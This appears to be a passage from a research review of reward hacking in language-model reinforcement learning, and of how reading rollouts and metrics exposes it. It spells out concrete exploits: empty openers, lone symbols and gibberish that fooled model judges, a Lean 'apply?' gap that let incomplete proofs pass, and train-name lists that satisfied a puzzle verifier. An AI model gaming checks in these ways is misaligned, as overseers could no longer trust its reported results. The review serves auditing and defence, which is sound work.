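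The same calculation shows why occasional human labels do little to deter hacking. If readers see only 0.125% of rollouts, a hack receives 3.5 almost every time, while an honest attempt receives 1.55. For hacking to have a lower average reward than an honest attempt, the penalty would have to exceed 1.95 / 0.00125 = 1,560, or 520 times the reward for passing the tests. Using the same labels to repair the checker removes the reward from every rollout that uses the exploit.

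Training against a judge also made it less accurate. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss these hacks. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same outputs, so auditors can't assume that a new model will catch what the first one missed.

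Some policies avoided the monitor's penalty by giving up on the task. Of 670 training runs, 12 degenerated, meaning their share of correct answers fell below half of the original model's without any recognised hack. Ten of these runs used a monitor, and two used a more finely graded reward. Typically, the monitor penalised most responses in a group, many of them wrongly. A few useless responses escaped the penalty, so they earned a higher reward than the other failures and GRPO reinforced them. The policies ended up writing programs that only printed "Hello, world!", blank space or nothing. Degeneration was most common, at 40% of runs, with a double-weight penalty that rose with the monitor's score.

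In medical chat, where the policy had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, Wong and colleagues combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems, which reduced the behaviour to the level of a run without the loophole. Easier problems also helped without a monitor, and in the coding task they reduced the share of runs that learned to hack from 100% to 60%.

Dropping detected hacks from training avoids teaching the policy what the monitor penalises, but it failed in 4 of 10 coding runs even with perfect labels. The labels counted a rollout as a hack only if it replaced the tests and did not also solve the problem. Rollouts that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training, which reinforced replacing the tests. A mathematics audit that records only whether the final answer is right would have the same gap, so readers should also mark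 correct rollouts that attempt a known exploit.

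## Cases in which reading rollouts found what the metrics had not shown

In the best-documented cases from mathematics and related tasks, people usually read the rollouts to find out why a metric had changed. The case closest to an exception involved a flaw in how formal proofs were checked.

### A run that ended in stock phrases

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a general reasoning dataset. The model generated four responses to each question, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct set the reward by comparing each response with the reference answer. The run took about 234 batches of 128 questions each.

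During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Neither happened in a comparison run that didn't collapse. But a policy that had learned to give only the final answer would also write short responses.

By the end of training, reading one rollout was enough to see what had gone wrong. When Zhao and colleagues gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. Twelve similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", made up another 5%. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

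The judge had looked reliable on ordinary responses. Five of the researchers labelled 500 responses without help from a language model and settled each label by majority vote. The judge's agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. But those responses were real attempts at an answer, so the test gave little evidence of how the judge would treat a response that contained only an opening phrase.

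Zhao and colleagues then tested judges on mathematics benchmarks, using ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table shows the average share of these responses that each judge accepted on GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (high-school competition problems) and AIME (harder competition problems).

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
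| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Same judge, reasoning first, majority of five verdicts | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Same judge, without the question in its prompt | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Leaving out the question is the easiest fix in the table. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to ignore the response, solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer with the reference. Without the question, a judge has nothing to solve. The change helped much less on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, where acceptance fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. The collapsed run also used general questions, so this fix might not have prevented the collapse.

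Zhao and colleagues responded to the collapse by building a judge, Master-RM-7B. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them all. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.90, so its resistance did not come from rejecting everything. However, these tests used fixed responses, and searches for new responses have fooled other retrained judges.

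### A reward surge and answers of one symbol

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, a mathematics dataset, with a two-stage verifier. A rule-based checker accepted answers that matched the reference, and a model judge reviewed the answers the checker rejected. The judge can accept correct answers in unusual notation, but a wrong answer earns reward if either stage accepts it.

The researchers had fine-tuned the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 examples. On a fixed set of answers that the rule-based checker had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. During reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged around iteration 450, but the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training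 with the original judge had produced an average of 57.3%, and training with the rule-based checker alone 55.0%.

That mismatch pointed to reward hacking. Huang and colleagues confirmed it using GPT-4o as an outside judge, whose scores fell steeply towards the end of the run while the training reward stayed high. They therefore detected the hacking from the metrics and learned how the exploit worked by reading the rollouts.

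On one problem, the policy had to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, with 0.3 as the reference answer. It answered "{". In its written reasoning, the judge treated the bracket as the set {0.3}, equated a one-element set with its element, and accepted the answer. On another problem, with the reference answer 2,039,191, the policy submitted a long string of random characters. The judge copied out the string and marked it as equivalent to the reference answer.

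Huang and colleagues expanded these two patterns into a test of 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted single symbols 29.5% of the time and gibberish 10.6% of the time. The original judge was also vulnerable, accepting symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8%, yet the policy trained against it showed no sign of exploiting these weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the original judge's weaknesses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both runs started from the same model. The fine-tuned judge's failure was probably not a fluke, since it failed on all three datasets tested, at around iteration 450 on DeepscaleR, 400 on a second mathematics dataset and 200 on general science questions. The evidence for the original judge is a single clean run. The prompts also differed. The fine-tuned judge's prompt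 included the problem, while the prompt that Huang and colleagues describe for judges without fine-tuning left it out.

The difference in prompts may also explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted single symbols 0.4% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on MATH, the same model accepted a blank space or a lone punctuation mark at least 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues left the problem out of their prompt and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. An audit that finds a judge safe with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe with another.

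The patterns that readers found also led Huang and colleagues to look for a judge that resisted the fake answers. They chose xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It accepted 0.2% of the single symbols and none of the gibberish. In a new run of 550 steps, the training reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's score, and accuracy on AIME problems was highest at the end.

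Reading rollouts would have taken little time compared with the run. Each run took about three days on 32 GPUs, so every day that an exploit went unnoticed wasted almost 770 GPU-hours. Checking 50 final answers at 4 minutes each takes a little over three hours, and rejecting a bracket as an answer takes less than 4 minutes.

### How far people agreed with GPT-4o

The evidence from Huang and colleagues' run depends on GPT-4o's verdicts, which had an overall kappa of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.98 against those of two human annotators. The annotators, who were volunteer classmates, labelled 200 responses from each of five datasets using the same instructions as GPT-4o. The table shows the agreement for each dataset, averaged over the two annotators.

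| Dataset | F1 score | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Math | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Agreement was slightly lower on Skywork-OR1, where the rule-based checkers also recognised the fewest correct mathematics answers. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other, so the table doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from ambiguous cases.

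High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that GPT-4o will reject an exploit, as Zhao and colleagues had found with their own judge. In their tests, GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as the answer to 10% of MATH problems. The steep fall in GPT-4o's scores during Huang and colleagues' run is better evidence that it can catch exploits, because it means GPT-4o rejected many of the answers that the fine-tuned judge was rewarding.

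### Perfect mathematics scores for nonsense

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He and others were training a model, using a language model to score its solutions. Training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved mathematics.

Reading the completions showed that they began with plausible working and then changed to "dhdhdhdh". The judge, which had not been trained on such strings, gave these solutions full marks. A reader who checked only the first lines of each solution could have missed the exploit, which was obvious by the end.

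A metric prompted the reading here too, but it seemed to show improvement. Nothing in Karpathy's account suggests that the team could have recognized the failure from the reward curve alone. The same is true of Su's question-answering run, in which the judge's scores rose sharply before Su found the fabricated context.

Karpathy told the story from memory, as an example in a longer argument, and did not give the model, laboratory or date, so nobody can check the details. The exploit he described is credible because Huang and colleagues documented nearly the same one with a named model and published examples.

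Karpathy also said that engineers can train against a model judge for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. This is hard to accept as stated, because Huang and colleagues trained with xVerify for 550 steps without visible hacking. However, xVerify had an easier task than the judges Karpathy was discussing, which give credit for partial solutions. It compared a final answer with a reference, and only after a rule-based checker had rejected the answer.

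He said the obvious repair is to add the nonsense string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but this produces a new judge with new weaknesses. He thought the weaknesses would probably become harder to find after several rounds, but he was not certain.

### Proofs with a hidden gap

In formal mathematics, a model writes its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The checker grades the whole proof in place of a final answer, so accepting an incomplete proof is like accepting a wrong answer. The checker is rule-based, and its core, the kernel, is small and well tested.

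DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from 2025, was one of the strongest at writing formal proofs in Lean. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and published its proofs. Rute (2025) reported on the Lean community's forum in May 2025 that at least three of these proofs relied on a bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a standard benchmark. The other two were for Putnam competition problems and came from the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

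The exploit worked as follows:

1. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing part of a proof. Normally, Lean warns the user when a proof contains one.
2. A command called "apply?" searches Lean's library for a useful result while a person is writing a proof. If it remains in the finished proof, it leaves a gap just as "sorry" does.
3. In Lean 4.9.0, when a proof combined "apply?" with a certain kind of type mismatch, the software around the kernel did not report the gap.
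4. It also did not pass the proof to the kernel, so the most trustworthy part of the system never checked it.
5. The checking program saw no error and counted the theorem as proved.

*LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, names the two faulty Putnam proofs. It also suggests that the bug may explain why the 7-billion-parameter model unexpectedly beat the 671-billion-parameter one on some problems about cardinal numbers, the sizes of infinite sets. The developers had discussed this result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". If the bug does explain it, a metric had counted an exploit as a new ability.

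It is less certain that training taught the model this exploit than that the flaw exists. Rute writes that the model learned it, and *LeanTree* says that the smaller model might have. The published proofs show what the finished model did, but only rollouts from training could show how often the exploit earned reward and whether it became more common.

It is also unclear how the problem was discovered. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who passed on concerns from the Lean forum that the Putnam proofs were nonsense and might hide a gap in "apply?". Someone who knows Lean could have spotted the command while reading, since it never belongs in a finished proof, but a newer version of Lean could also have exposed the gap automatically. The case shows that outsiders found what the developers' checks had missed, but it is not firm evidence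 that they found it by reading alone.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another faulty proof, which the 7-billion-parameter model wrote for a 1997 Putnam problem. It is laid out as a proof by induction, with a base case and an inductive step that tries several automatic methods and falls back on "apply?" when they fail. The checking server searched the text for the word "sorry", found none and accepted the proof. When the researchers had Lean list the axioms the proof depended on, the list included the one that stands for a missing proof.

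One command revealed the gap, so an automatic check can catch this exploit on every rollout once somebody knows about it. *LeanTree* bans "apply?" unless the user asks for it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces the bug to versions of Lean before 4.20.0 and recommends that engineers use a repaired version, check the list of axioms and apply the strictest checks when they set rewards. Banning one command would leave other weak points, such as "native_decide", a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Bugs in the compiler have let people prove false statements.

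The repair spread slowly. When *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* appeared in August 2026, more than a year after Rute's post, its checking server still accepted the faulty proof.

### A rule-based verifier for logic puzzles

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a study outside mathematics, describes an inconspicuous exploit of a rule-based verifier. Each puzzle describes a set of trains, some going east and some west. The model has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle.

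A model can satisfy this verifier by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some answers from GPT-5-mini did so openly. GPT-5 produced a version that looked more like a real solution because it had the form of a general rule, but it named particular cars.

Helff and colleagues detected these shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars while keeping colours and other properties the same. A real rule still works after this change, whereas a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 458 shortcuts in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half.

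They then trained two copies of a model with the same method and different verifiers. With the original verifier, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles appeared midway through training and kept growing. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

The reward curve would not have revealed this exploit, because rewards rose as they would in a successful run. A person who read a few answers would have recognised the plain lists and, with more care, the disguised ones. But the published counts come from the automatic check, so the study doesn't show that anyone discovered the exploit by reading answers. Helff and colleagues say it remains open whether the result extends to mathematics. Their test has no direct equivalent for final answers, because nobody can apply an answer such as 5,050 to a second problem to see whether it still works.

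### Why the published cases are not typical

All the exploits of model judges described here became extreme. Zhao and colleagues' policy used stock openers for 99% of questions, Huang and colleagues' run collapsed, and Karpathy's team saw a perfect score. Exploits this extreme are easy to notice and interesting to report. An exploit that levels off at 1% of rewarded rollouts leaves the reward curve and response length almost unchanged, so engineers who don't read rollouts would not know to report it.

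Researchers rarely publish audits that find nothing. The audits of counterexamples and of competitive programming solutions are exceptions because they found few or no accepted errors. But both mainly covered answers to test problems, so they don't show what a clean audit of a training run looks like.

Selective publication can greatly distort the record of audits. Suppose 100 teams audit their runs and 5 find an exploit. If half of the teams that find one publish the result, but only 2% of the others do, the literature will contain on average 2.5 audits with an exploit and 1.9 without. A reader would conclude that more than half of audits find an exploit, when only 5% do. These numbers are invented, but whenever teams that find an exploit are more likely to publish, the literature will overstate how often audits find one.

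Published accounts may also understate the role of reading rollouts. A paper typically shows two curves diverging, then gives examples of the exploit. The team may have made the discovery in that order, or someone may have noticed strange rollouts first and plotted the curves afterwards. Few papers record the order, but Zhao and colleagues write that the problem first surfaced when training collapsed, which suggests that the metrics came first.

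Other cases are missing from the public record because they are kept secret. Karpathy's example became public through a remark in an interview, and the Lean flaw became public because DeepSeek had released the proofs, which let outsiders examine them. Laboratories rarely release training rollouts, so outsiders can seldom do that kind of check on an ordinary mathematics run.

### Why model judges appear more often than rule-based checkers

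Part of the imbalance is probably real. A policy can fool a model judge with a single symbol because the judge has no fixed definition of a match, whereas exploiting a rule-based checker requires a fault in its definition. The rewards in Huang and colleagues' rule-based run stayed close to GPT-4o's scores throughout.

Their measurements also suggest roughly how many wrong answers such a checker accepts at the start of training. Judged against GPT-4o's verdicts, 0.1% to 1.2% of the answers that HuggingFace's checker accepted were wrong, depending on which of four mathematics datasets was used. At 1.2%, auditors would need to read 249 accepted answers for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. Few teams read that many, and a single odd case might not lead them to investigate.

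Huang and colleagues published the scores from the xVerify run, which allows a closer estimate of how much could remain hidden during training. At seven checkpoints, the reward exceeded GPT-4o's score by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Two separate samples of 1,000 responses would usually differ by more than that by chance, so both scores probably cover the same responses. If so, the largest gap corresponds to about 0.7% of rewarded rollouts. The true share of rewarded rollouts with wrong answers could be higher, because any correct answers that xVerify rejected would narrow the gap.

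The way researchers look for exploits also explains part of the imbalance. GPT-4o used the same stored reference answers as the rule-based checker, so comparing their scores is much better at exposing a judge that accepts "{" than a checker that rewards answers matching a wrong reference.

### Whether reading alone has exposed a quiet exploit

None of these cases shows a person finding a quiet exploit of a rule-based checker for final answers in mathematics by reading rollouts alone. The closest ones each differ in an important way:

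- The Lean flaw affected a rule-based verifier and left ordinary-looking scores, but it concerned formal proofs, came to light after training, and may not have been found by reading alone.
- The logic puzzles had a quiet exploit of a rule-based verifier, but an automatic test measured it.
- The audit of leaky code tests relied on people to decide which programs were wrong, but a larger set of tests had already picked out the suspicious ones.

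Researchers have also planted loopholes in rule-based mathematics verifiers, such as accepting any negative number as correct. Policies learned to exploit this loophole while their reasoning still looked normal. These experiments show that hidden exploits are possible, but the researchers knew what to look for.

The lack of a published case is weak evidence that such exploits are rare. Suppose one run in ten contained such an exploit, and 1% of the affected teams read enough rollouts to find it and published it. Among 100 runs, the expected number of published cases would be 0.1, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90%. If no run contained an exploit, that chance would be 100%, which is only slightly higher.

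The evidence would be stronger if teams read a fixed number of rewarded rollouts at regular intervals, recorded their findings before looking at the other metrics, and published the results whether or not they were interesting. Wrong reference answers are the most promising thing to look for, because a rule-based checker rewards every rollout that matches one, and those rollouts look ordinary.
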